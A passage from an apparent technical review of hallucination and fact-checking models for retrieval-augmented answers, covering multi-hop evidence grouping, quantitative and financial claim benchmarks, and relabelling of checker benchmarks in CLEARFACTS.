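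A link that many routes use tends to connect clusters of chunks that have few other connections. The system starts with the busiest link and merges the chunks at its two ends into a group. It then moves to the next busiest link and so on, skipping any merger that would make a group longer than 1,024 tokens. This is meant to group passages about different but connected subjects, such as Tianjin Quanjian and Cannavaro. The grouping doesn't use the question or answer, so two passages that are both needed can still end up in different groups.

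HHEM scores each group against a hypothesis of the form "The answer to [question] is: [answer]". A second model, called a reranker, rates how relevant each group is to the answer. The final score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_k w_k e_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $e_k$ is the entailment score of group $k$ and $w_k$ is its share of the total relevance. The system passes the answer if $S$ is above 0.4. Because the weights add up to 1, $S$ can never exceed the highest entailment score of any group. The reranker can therefore reduce the influence of irrelevant groups, but it can't save an answer that HHEM rejects in every group.

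With HHEM, the whole system has about 560 million parameters, 480 million of them in the reranker. A check takes 85 milliseconds on a fast consumer graphics card, compared with 165 for MiniCheck-FT5 alone. Grouping takes about 18 of those 85 milliseconds.

### Where the improvement comes from

Yang and Huang removed parts of the system and tested it again on the hard level. The scoring step in this table includes HHEM, the reranker and the rephrased hypothesis, and all four versions cut the documents into chunks:

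| | Without the scoring step | With the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Without grouping | 51.9% | 63.1% |
| With grouping | 59.4% | 82.7% |

Grouping alone adds 7.5 points and the scoring step alone adds 11.2. Using both adds 30.8, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. Yang and Huang call grouping the main cause of the improvement, but removing it from the combined method lowers the result by 19.6 points, compared with 23.3 for removing the scoring step.

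The figures without the scoring step are hard to interpret. The version with grouping but no scoring took 31 milliseconds, the time the other steps take alone, so HHEM apparently did not run. Yang and Huang don't explain how that version produced a verdict. HHEM run in the ordinary way is a more useful baseline, and it scored 52.5% on the hard level. Adding chunking, the reranker and the rephrased hypothesis raised the score to 63.1%, and adding grouping raised it to 82.7%. From that baseline, grouping accounts for about two-thirds of the 30-point gain.

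That share is uncertain because Yang and Huang never removed the reranker or the rephrased hypothesis separately. They also didn't compare their grouping with a simpler one, such as joining passages in their original order up to the same length. Giving HHEM more text at once makes it more likely that both pieces of evidence are in the same premise, so the links and routes may matter less than the length of the groups.

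Kumar's results suggest that more natural wording could improve the hypothesis too. An early version of one experiment turned every question into a statement beginning "The answer of", much like Yang and Huang's template. Replacing these with ordinary statements raised the AUC from 0.779 to 0.840. The template is still probably better than a bare answer.

Most other entailment models also improved when Yang and Huang used them in place of HHEM. AlignScore-large and three general NLI models, which scored close to chance without grouping, gained 17 to 24 points on the hard level. MiniCheck-FT5 gained 6.7 points and TrueTeacher lost 0.9. Grouping therefore helps least when the model can already combine evidence or handle a long premise. HHEM also gained less on other benchmarks: 8.0 points on HaluEval and 9.6 on HaluBench, a collection of retrieved answers from several fields. On HaluBench,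 the grouped version reached 70.1%, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4o.

### Other ways to connect the evidence

A more direct approach is to score every pair of passages. Five passages make ten pairs, but twenty make 190, and with more pairs, an irrelevant one is more likely to score highly. Kumar scored all pairs of the top five HotPotQA passages, using hypotheses without the answer. The highest-scoring pair was the correct one only 44.4% of the time.

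Splitting the question worked better in Kumar's tests. In the Cannavaro example, a system could first ask who manages Tianjin Quanjian and then ask about Cannavaro's earlier career, so each step would need only one passage. Kumar used MuSiQue, a dataset of two- to four-step questions that includes the smaller question for each step. When the hypothesis came from the original question, the model identified the paragraph for a later step barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.546. The AUC was 0.840 when the hypothesis came from the smaller question.

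The dataset supplied those smaller questions, but a working system has to write its own. An open model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.637 when it wrote the questions after reading the top retrieved paragraph. Without the paragraph it reached 0.533, slightly worse than using the original question. Even with the paragraph, it lost nearly all of its advantage on questions with three or four steps, possibly because Kumar asked it for only one follow-up question.

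None of these methods helps if the search never found the evidence. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined what a step-by-step retrieval system had fetched for MuSiQue questions. The passages contained enough to answer the first step 68.5% of the time, but the fourth step only 18.5%. If the language model still gives the right answer, probably from its training, a checker is correct to flag it as unsupported. A low score on a multi-hop answer therefore doesn't show whether the checker failed to connect the passages or a passage was missing.

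### How common such claims are

HotPotQA-Derived contains only questions that need two documents. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, looked for multi-hop claims in RAGTruth, whose responses come from language models doing ordinary tasks. GPT-4o turned each source document into a list of relations, each joining two people, places or things. It then picked out the relations that a claim depends on. The number of hops is the size of the largest connected set among them. The researchers counted only supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no matching relations in the document. They did the same for MiniCheck's document-to-claim training data:

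| Hops | RAGTruth data-to-text | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth questions | MiniCheck training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

In RAGTruth, about half of the supported claims in answers to questions link two or more relations, as do 57% of those in summaries and data-to-text responses. In MiniCheck's data, the share is 29%.

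These counts probably overstate how often a checker has to combine separate passages. "Ines Tarrant designed the library's reading room" would count as two hops, because Tarrant designed the room and the room belongs to the library, even if a single passage contained that exact sentence. Of RAGTruth's three tasks, only question answering uses several retrieved passages. The number of hops also depends on how finely GPT-4o divides a sentence, and Lei and colleagues write that the right level of detail is hard to define.

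Their method also misses some real reasoning. If a document lists a shop as open on Monday and on Tuesday, no single relation matches the claim that it opens two days a week. The comparison with MiniCheck is incomplete because it counts only the document-to-claim half of MiniCheck's synthetic data, where summaries have at most 15 words and so little room for several relations. It leaves out the other half, in which every fact takes two sentences to establish.

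A later audit found much less need to combine evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 development examples from LLM-AggreFact. They kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the human label and sorted the reasoning into six types. The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Checking a claim step by step was the rarest type, and its highest share in any dataset was about 0.9% of cases, in RAGTruth.

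Combining several pieces of information was uncommon overall but occurred in about half of the AggreFact-CNN examples. Those claims are whole summaries, so a checker may need several parts of the article simply because the summary makes several statements, not because any single statement needs more than one passage to support it.

The audit may understate the benchmark's difficulty, because Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the 21% of examples that GPT-4o mini got wrong, and these probably include many of the hardest. They also report 27,988 cases of direct matching, which is more than the number of examples they kept, so either some examples were counted more than once or the figure is wrong.

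Lei and colleagues' results and the audit can both be right, because a single sentence in the source can state several connected relations. Claims that need separate passages are probably much rarer in these benchmarks than the hop counts suggest, but they may still cause many of the mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a verifier with 1 billion parameters and classified its errors on LLM-AggreFact. It failed to combine evidence in 4.6% of all examples and was misled by shared wording in 5.3%.

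### Training checkers to combine evidence

Lei and colleagues used their lists of relations to make harder training data. GPT-4o wrote some claims by turning questions and answers from HotPotQA and MuSiQue into statements, and others from chains of three or four connected relations in a news article. To make many of the unfaithful examples, it removed one of the relations from the document, so the claim lost part of its support while most of the text stayed the same. Lei and colleagues added about 16,700 such examples to MiniCheck's data and trained three models, each built on the same base as a MiniCheck model. With a separate threshold for each dataset, the new models scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on LLM-AggreFact than the matching MiniCheck models.

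They also tested whether checkers use all the evidence. From WiCE, they took supported claims that need more than one sentence of evidence, then deleted sentences so that no complete set of evidence remained. A checker should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. MiniCheck-FT5 did both for 28.9% of the claims, and the FactCG model with the same base did so for 32.3%. After the deletion, MiniCheck-FT5 still accepted 63% of the claims it had accepted with the full document, and the FactCG model still accepted 54% of those it had accepted.

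So these checkers often accept a claim on partial evidence, the opposite of the failure in the CityA example. Some of these acceptances may be correct, because another sentence can contain the same information as the deleted one, as in the shortened paragraphs in MiniCheck's training data. But when passages are joined, a checker may accept a claim because they are about the right subject, even though a connecting fact is missing.

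Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested checkers on two harder sets. Hover contains claims based on HotPotQA that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench combines nine datasets with complicated sources such as financial tables, so it tests more than the ability to connect passages. After correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases, the researchers had 281 claims from Hover and 238 from CoverBench. The scores are macro F1:

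| Checker | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI only | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck: the same model, with added multi-hop data | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| OpenAI's o1, with examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 75.1 |

The o1 judge had the highest overall score in the study. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B trailed it by about 10 points on Hover and 16 on CoverBench, but by only 3.4 points on LLM-AggreFact's datasets.

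To make the multi-hop data, researchers had a large Llama model take a fact from one Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer the question from another article. For example, the model took the fact that computers execute programs from the article on computers, then used another article to answer what a program is. After several rounds, it wrote a statement that depends on all the facts. The researchers made unfaithful examples by removing some of the supporting articles or changing a detail in the statement.

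Adding about 25,000 of these examples closed just over half of the gap between the ANLI-only model and o1 on Hover, and just under half on CoverBench. On LLM-AggreFact's datasets the score rose by only 0.3 points, so testing only on that benchmark would have shown almost no benefit. The ANLI-only model had fewer training examples in total, which may explain some of the difference. The remaining gap on CoverBench may also be larger than it appears in the table, since in a more detailed breakdown, where most models score somewhat higher, o3-mini without examples reached 84.1 and ClearCheck's best score was 69.0.

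Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker, on FactCG's data, adding explanations written by a larger model and a stage of reinforcement learning. It scored 82.9 on the corrected version of Hover, the same as GPT-5.2, a leading general model. ClearCheck scored 80.3 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 74.9. The model may have benefited from familiar material, since Hover's claims and part of FaithLens's training data both come from HotPotQA. FactCG had the same advantage but scored only 73.1. It is much smaller and gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, so multi-hop examples alone were evidently not enough for a model of that size.

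## Altered numbers and units: tests on quantitative claims

A number can be hard to check even when all the evidence is in one passage. Suppose a passage reads: "The reactor ran at 95°C for 90 minutes and converted 1,840 of the 2,000 grams." An answer could report these figures in several ways:

| Claim | Supported? | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It ran at 59°C. | No | Notice two swapped digits |
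| It ran at 368.15 K. | Yes | Convert the unit by adding 273.15 |
| It ran for an hour and a half. | Yes | Match words to digits and hours to minutes |
| It converted about 1,800 grams. | Yes | Allow for rounding |
| It converted 92% of the material. | Yes | Divide 1,840 by 2,000 |
| It converted 9.2% of the material. | No | Divide, then notice the misplaced decimal point |

The wrong temperature looks more like the passage than the correct one in kelvins, so a checker that relies on similar wording will tend to accept the wrong temperature and reject the correct one. The rounded figure is a different problem because human annotators also disagree about how much rounding to allow.

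### Five kinds of quantity error

A benchmark from July 2026 tests these skills directly. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, took 741 sentences containing quantities from papers in biomedicine, materials science and computer science. A language model rewrote them into 1,500 one-sentence summaries, most of them with a deliberate error. A checker has to give each summary one of five labels:

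| Label | Source | Summary | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95°C | 368.15 K | 333 |
| Unit error: a different physical quantity | 12 nM | 12 mg/mL | 236 |
| Scale error: wrong by a factor of ten or more | 92% conversion | 9.2% conversion | 240 |
| Relation error: a smaller change, a reversed comparison or a value given to the wrong thing | after 24 hours | after 48 hours | 290 |
| Unsupported: an added claim | – | "the highest ever reported" | 401 |

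The largest group, the unsupported summaries, tests whether a checker notices added phrases, and the numbers in those summaries may all be right.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries and labelled them, and GPT-5.4 mini labelled them independently. The two models agreed on 1,360 of the 1,500 summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88), and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the other 140. In a human check of 50 items, 47 labels matched. The three mismatches were all between scale and relation errors, so they would not affect a system that only has to detect whether a summary is wrong.

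Zhang tested six existing checkers, three large language models and a rule-based program called UnitGraph Verifier. The program extracts quantities from both sentences, looks up their units in a registry and compares the values. It also searches for reversed comparisons and for phrases such as "statistically significant" that appear only in the summary. The table gives each system's macro-F1 over the five labels:

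| Checker | Macro-F1 | F1 on "correct" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling everything "correct" | 0.073 | 0.363 |
| VeriFastScore | 0.073 | 0.363 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.155 | 0.000 |
| FactCG | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.229 | 0.353 |
| ModernBERT, general NLI model | 0.275 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.295 | 0.714 |
| UnitGraph Verifier | 0.537 | 0.413 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.899 | 0.855 |
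| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.983 |

The macro-F1 scores understate the existing checkers' performance. These checkers output only whether a source supports a claim, so Zhang used fixed rules to turn each "no" into one of the four error labels. The rules never produce "scale error", so all six checkers score zero on that label, even if they rejected every summary with a misplaced decimal point. As a result, a checker with perfect yes-or-no verdicts could not score above about 0.75.

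The last column is fairer because a "yes" always becomes "correct". On that measure, MiniCheck-FT5 and the general NLI model do much better than the rule-based program, although the program has nearly twice their macro-F1. MiniCheck-FT5's 0.714 is still well below the fine-tuned model's 0.855. VeriFastScore apparently accepted every summary. Granite Guardian accepted none of the correct ones, which suggests a mistake in its setup or in how its output was read. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same scores as Granite Guardian on the error labels, so it probably rejected nearly everything too.

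The fine-tuned ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads text and outputs a label rather than more text. It has 400 million parameters and started from the general NLI model in the table. Training on about 1,200 labelled examples raised its macro-F1 from 0.275 to 0.899, partly because the trained model can use all five labels. The test may also have been easy for it, because one language model wrote all the summaries and most source sentences appear about twice. Zhang balanced the training and test sets by label, so one summary of a sentence could be in the training set and another in the test set. Claude Opus 4.7's lead also calls for caution, because that model decided 9% of the labels.

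### Equivalent quantities and a symbolic repair

The fine-tuned encoder's weakest label was "correct". To find out why, Zhang rewrote correct summaries in ways that preserve their meaning and counted how many the encoder still accepted:

| Rewrite | Summaries | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another word for a comparison, such as "elevated" for "higher" | 22 | 100% |
| Unit names in words, such as "kelvin" for "K" | 30 | 96.7% |
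| Scientific notation | 25 | 68.0% |
| An equivalent quantity in another unit | 181 | 36.5% |

The encoder accepted only 66 of the 181 summaries with converted units (36.5%). It labelled 99 of the others as scale errors, apparently because it compared the digits and ignored the change of unit. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4%, so large language models make this mistake too, though less often. The rule-based program accepted only 48.1%, even though it can look up the conversions. It probably failed to extract some quantities or paired them wrongly.

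Zhang's fix, called symbolic augmentation, uses the program's rules to make training data. The unit registry treats 95°C and 368.15 K as the same temperature, so it can also replace one with the other in a correct summary, and the label stays right without further annotation. Adding about 155 such summaries to the 1,200 training examples raised acceptance of converted quantities from 36.5% to 98.2%. Acceptance of scientific notation also rose, from 68% to 96%, and macro-F1 hardly changed, at 0.902.

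Other ways of using the program failed. When the encoder received the program's verdict as an extra input, its macro-F1 fell to 0.879. When it was trained on the program's labels instead of the original ones, the score fell to 0.622, and with more of the program's labels it fell to 0.518. The program's labels match the benchmark's only 53.1% of the time, although the conversions the program generates are nearly always right.

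The 98.2% does not prove that the encoder learned to convert units. The same code made the training examples and the test, so both contain the same kinds of conversion. All the converted summaries in the test are correct, so a model that accepted any change from Celsius to kelvins would pass, even if it accepted a wrong value such as 386.15 K for 95°C. A fuller test would pair each right conversion with a wrong one.

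Results on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, leave the same doubt. The augmented encoder was right on 171 of 206 claims, up from 164 before augmentation. It accepted nine more of the supported claims but also two more of the contradicted ones, so it may simply have become more likely to accept claims of either kind.

### Changing the numbers in real claims

In two studies, Peter Aarnes and Vinay Setty altered claims from QuanTemp, a 2024 collection of fact-checked numerical claims paired with evidence. They tested general language models as verifiers, not NLI encoders, and the models answered "true" or "false". The results therefore apply more to LLM judges than to small entailment models.

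In *NumPert* (2025), Aarnes and Setty took true claims and altered the numbers in six ways so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. The right answer for every altered claim is therefore "false". In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), they used the same six alterations to test newer models and to train some of their own. The table gives the percentage of right answers for GPT-5.4 Pro and for three versions of the open model Qwen3-8B: untuned, tuned only on QuanTemp's original claims, and tuned on a mixture of original and altered claims.

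| Claims | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, original claims only | Qwen, with altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | fell to 3.5% | 78.1 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Random number | 12 points → 47 points | 90.1 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Wrong range | 30 million → 10–15 million | 93.4 | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 |
| Wrong approximation | 50 years → about 5 years | 92.7 | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 |
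| Wrong number in words | 3.5% → thirty-five percent | 86.1 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| Minus sign | 5% → -5% | 39.2 | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
| Masked number | 3.5% → #### | 17.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| All altered claims | | 74.0 | 62.8 | 8.7 | 97.7 |

Ordinary training reduced accuracy on altered claims the most. The Qwen model tuned on original claims recognised 95.8% of the true ones, but it still called more than nine in ten of them true after the number had changed. The untuned model got 62.8% of the altered claims right, so the training had largely destroyed the model's existing ability to detect them. The tuned model had evidently learned to separate true claims from false ones by something other than the numbers, perhaps the subject or the wording. Its score on unaltered claims does not reveal this problem.

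GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 74.0% is low mainly because of the masked numbers. Aarnes and Setty count "the rate fell to ####" as false because the number is missing, but the evidence doesn't contradict it, and a reader could reasonably call it incomplete or impossible to judge. In the 2025 study, no model got more than 26% of the masked claims right when given only instructions. Aarnes and Setty read the models' reasoning and found that the models often treated the marks as a blank and filled in the number from the evidence.

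Masked numbers make up 216 of the 1,029 altered claims. Weighting the other five kinds by their number of claims gives these approximate averages:

| Model | All altered claims | Without masked numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 74% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 63% | 77% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned with altered claims | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned with altered claims | 98% | 97% |

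Without the masked claims, the best Qwen model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro shrinks from 24 points to 10. Aarnes and Setty also report that their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats GPT-5.4 Pro by at least 14 points when the masked claims are included but is slightly behind without them. The claims altered with minus signs are questionable too, because models often ignored the signs as typing errors. Leaving out both kinds of claim raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score to about 90%. Answers in a retrieval system are unlikely to contain a row of hash marks, as the masked claims do, so subtler alterations, such as a wrong range or a wrong number in words, are the more relevant test.

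Models can also reject a correct number when it is written differently. In the 2025 study, Aarnes and Setty replaced exact figures in true claims with ranges that contain them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.7% of the original claims but only 43.9% of those with ranges, and GPT-4o fell from 80.0% to 55.3%. GPT-5 hardly changed, from 76.2% to 73.4%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro reject more than a fifth of QuanTemp's true claims even when the numbers are unchanged, so most of their false alarms have causes other than rewritten numbers.

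Including examples of altered claims in the prompt can help a model catch them and takes less work than training, but it also makes the model stricter in general. With such examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode caught 88.2% of the claims with minus signs, up from 58.8%, but accepted 63.1% of the original true claims, down from 71.5%. In one case, a model treated the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 as minor without the examples, but as a reason to reject the claim with them.

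### What training on altered claims teaches

The tuned Qwen models mostly learned to detect the kinds of alteration they were trained on. When Aarnes and Setty left masked numbers out of the training data, accuracy on them fell to 13.4%. When they left out numbers written as words, accuracy on those fell to 62.0%. Leaving out random replacements or approximations made little difference to how well the model detected them, probably because it learned the same skill from the other alterations.

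The models learned more than how to spot clumsy edits, however. Across true and false claims together, training raised accuracy from 88.0% to 95.5% when the new number was within 10% of the old one, and from 96.7% to 99.6% when it differed by more than 100%. A model that only recognised edited text should have gained at least as much on the most conspicuous changes. The training also worked in Spanish, where the tuned model was right on 97.1% of claims made false by a changed number, despite having trained on no Spanish claims.

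A harder test changes the evidence and leaves the claim alone. VitaminC, the fact-checking dataset that helped the SummaC models, pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which a changed number makes one version support the claim and the other refute it. They counted a pair as right only if the model judged both versions correctly:

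| Qwen3-8B | VitaminC pairs | VitaminC, single items | QuanTemp, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 84.3% | 91.0% | – |
| Trained on QuanTemp | 54.5% | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| Trained on VitaminC | 96.6% | 98.1% | 80.9% |
| Trained on both | 97.2% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Training on altered QuanTemp claims made the model much worse on this test. In one typical mistake, it classified "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". The model had learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works when the claim gives an exact figure but fails when it says "more than", "at least" or "under". Training on both datasets fixed this without reducing performance on either.

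A checker for retrieved answers needs both skills, because the claim and the passages change with every question. These results also apply only when the model already has the right evidence. The alterations do not include unit conversions, date calculations or numbers in tables, so a model that scores 98% on both tests could still reject a claim of 368.15 K when the passage says 95°C.

### Numbers in financial filings

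Company reports contain many figures that an answer can misquote, and readers have to calculate many others themselves. PHANTOM, a 2025 benchmark, tests detectors on questions about filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each question, a Llama model wrote a faithful answer and an unfaithful one. The benchmark surrounds the evidence with up to 30,000 tokens of other text from filings.

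In *Beyond Binary Detection* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and Wang found that unfaithful answers in PHANTOM average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. A detector could therefore do well by flagging long answers without checking any figures. The presence of digits barely helps distinguish the two, since 71% of the unfaithful answers and 67% of the faithful ones contain them.

Chen and colleagues then generated new errors of nine kinds, checked that each answer really was unfaithful, and ran an LLM judge on them. The table shows six of the nine:

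| Kind of error | Unfaithful answers | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8% |
| Dates and periods | 441 | 11.1% |
| Names of people, companies and other entities | 357 | 17.6% |
| Reasoning | 400 | 38.2% |
| Written in PHANTOM's original style | 301 | 46.8% |

Altered numbers were among the easiest errors for this judge to catch. They were usually short edits to an otherwise correct answer, which the judge caught more reliably than long rewrites. The result is consistent with GPT-5.4 Pro's scores of 86% to 93% on ordinary number changes in QuanTemp. The figure for dates is less certain, because the same judge has a perfect score on them in another table in the study.

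The judge's overall accuracy was 80.2%. Flagging every answer would score 89%, because 3,654 of the 4,086 answers are unfaithful. But the miss rates for all nine kinds of error imply that the judge wrongly flagged only about 3% of the faithful answers, so its balanced accuracy was about 88%. Chen and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 95.6% with a new prompt that has the judge first decide whether an answer is unfaithful and then identify the kind of error. That prompt also gives the judge the correct answer, which a working system would not have, so 95.6% is not a fair estimate of the judge's accuracy in use.

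### Recalculating figures from tables

Some financial claims cannot be checked by finding a matching number, because the number appears nowhere in the filing. An example in Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, is the claim that a company's operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. The filing gives operating income of $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion in 2023, and $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion in 2022. The improvement is

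$$\frac{12.1}{52.3} - \frac{10.8}{49.1} \approx 23.14\% - 22.00\% = 1.14 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the claim is wrong. An entailment model that reads all four figures still has to do two divisions and a subtraction before it can compare anything.

The paper's system, FinGround, splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types. For a claim that quotes a figure, it looks for a table cell with the same value, unit, company and period. For a calculated figure, it chooses one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the table and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter language model judges the remaining claims.

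Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 about financial reports. Calculated figures were the least reliable part of those answers, and 28.4% of them were wrong. Across all claims, FinGround had an F1 of 91.4%, an early version of HHEM had 76.3%, and FActScore had 76.7%. FActScore splits answers into facts and here used GPT-4o to check them. On calculated figures alone, the gap between FinGround and FActScore was much wider, at 90.2% to 58.4%.

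Recalculation accounts for only part of FinGround's lead. Its language model was trained on 3,200 financial examples, while HHEM initially had none. HHEM reached 81.7% after the researchers adjusted it with 500 such examples and gave it the same retrieved passages. In a separate comparison on 200 calculated figures, FinGround caught every error and FActScore caught 57%, but the two systems also differ in how they split claims and find evidence. FinGround's F1 was 98.5% in that comparison and 90.2% for calculated figures in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

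Recalculation also depends on retrieving the inputs. During a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed. About 15 of them were calculated figures whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages.

Small errors remain hard to catch even for FinGround, a system built for numbers. On 50 claims with a value within 5% of the correct one, it caught only 71.4% of the errors. With stricter numerical limits, it caught 89% of such errors, but its false-alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

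No single tolerance suits every claim. In the margin example, a careful writer would round 1.14 to 1.1, a difference of 3.5%. If FinGround's 0.5% limit is relative to the size of the figure, the system would reject that correct answer. A looser limit can accept wrong ones. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a rule-based score for summaries that treats two numbers as matching if they are within 5% of each other. It would accept revenue of $40.5 billion when the source figure is $42.3 billion. Basing the tolerance on the number of digits in the claim would work better, because it would allow "about $40 billion" but not "$40.5 billion".

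## CLEARFACTS: when the checker and the human label disagree

A benchmark has to label a claim even when the right label is partly a matter of judgement, such as whether "about 1,800 grams" fairly reports 1,840. A checker's score measures how well its verdicts match these labels. When a verdict and a label differ, the checker may be wrong, the annotator may have made a mistake, or the case may have no settled answer. An ordinary score counts all three as errors by the checker.

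Seo and colleagues tried to distinguish checker errors from labeling errors, using claims from 14 benchmarks (the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench). They produced a corrected benchmark called CLEARFACTS and a separate set of ambiguous claims called GRAYFACTS. The Hover and CoverBench scores for multi-hop claims come from CLEARFACTS.

### From 1,749 claims to 344

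The researchers first removed claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They used a Llama model to find these, which removed about 42% of the claims. They removed another 3% that were nearly copied from the document. After balancing supported and unsupported claims, they had 1,749 left.

Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 700 claims (40%). A small model, GPT-4o mini, checked whether the reasoning in those cases covered every part of the claim, led logically to the verdict, and was sound at each step, with a separate prompt for each check. People inspected only the 344 cases where the reasoning passed all three checks.

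Five of the researchers inspected the cases. Two people reviewed each case, which took about four minutes. They read the document, the claim and the model's reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label counted as a mistake. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, the case counted as a model error. The remaining cases counted as ambiguous.

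| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o mini had already rejected the reasoning in about 350 other cases, where the original label stood and nobody rechecked it, so these figures don't show that the models were at fault in only a fifth of all disagreements.

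In nearly half of the 68 model errors, the model missed a detail of the claim. For example, GPT-4o accepted that a Formula One manager was his father's "youngest son", although the document doesn't give the birth order. In another case, it rejected a correct infection rate because it counted 13 vaccinated volunteers in a table that lists 14. GPT-4o mini had approved the reasoning in both cases.

In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, but these were all claims on which people and models had already disagreed. Assuming the annotators would have agreed on all of the other 1,405 claims, their agreement over the whole collection would be about 91%. After this round, Seo and colleagues rechecked 171 cases in which at least one annotator had found nothing debatable, to correct clear mistakes.

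### What makes a claim ambiguous

The researchers sorted the 159 ambiguous claims by the main cause of the doubt:

| Kind | Share | What the document contains | What the claim says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | A fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording has several readings | 29.6% | A bookmaker says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The bookmaker apologises |
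| Knowledge: the reader needs outside facts | 20.1% | A phonetic symbol for a sound in the Araona language | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the answer depends on rounding | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | Around 198 pounds |
| Other | 2.5% | – | – |

Some of these are more debatable than others. Few readers would object to "around 198 pounds", but the bookmaker's statement could reasonably be read as an apology or a refusal to apologize.

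A claim can also be ambiguous in more than one way. In an example from AggreFact-CNN, the verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team. A model treated them as the same and accepted the claim. To follow this reasoning, a reader has to work out from the context that "United" means Manchester United, since other clubs share that word, and also know that the Red Devils are Manchester United, which the document doesn't explain. Seo and colleagues classified the case as knowledge-level ambiguity and later noticed the contextual ambiguity too.

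A football fan would make both inferences without noticing. To that reader, the claim would be as well supported as "There are Algerians in France" is by a sentence about Algerians in Paris. An annotator who doesn't follow football would see two different names and mark the claim as unsupported.

Models also accept fewer ambiguous claims when the prompt is stricter. With a prompt that asked only whether the document strongly implied the claim, OpenAI's o1 accepted about 86% of them. With a prompt that contained nine worked examples and told it to use only information in the document, it accepted 60%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 85% to 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56% to 39%. The checkers also differ by kind of ambiguity. Under the first prompt, o1 accepted all 16 numerical cases, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted five.

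### How the new labels change the ranking

Seo and colleagues compared nine models on the original collection and on CLEARFACTS, which has the corrected labels and leaves out the ambiguous claims. They also scored the models on GRAYFACTS using the original labels. The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine, with their ranks in brackets:

| Model | Original labels | CLEARFACTS | Gain | GRAYFACTS |
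|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 7.8 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 12.7 | 9.4 |
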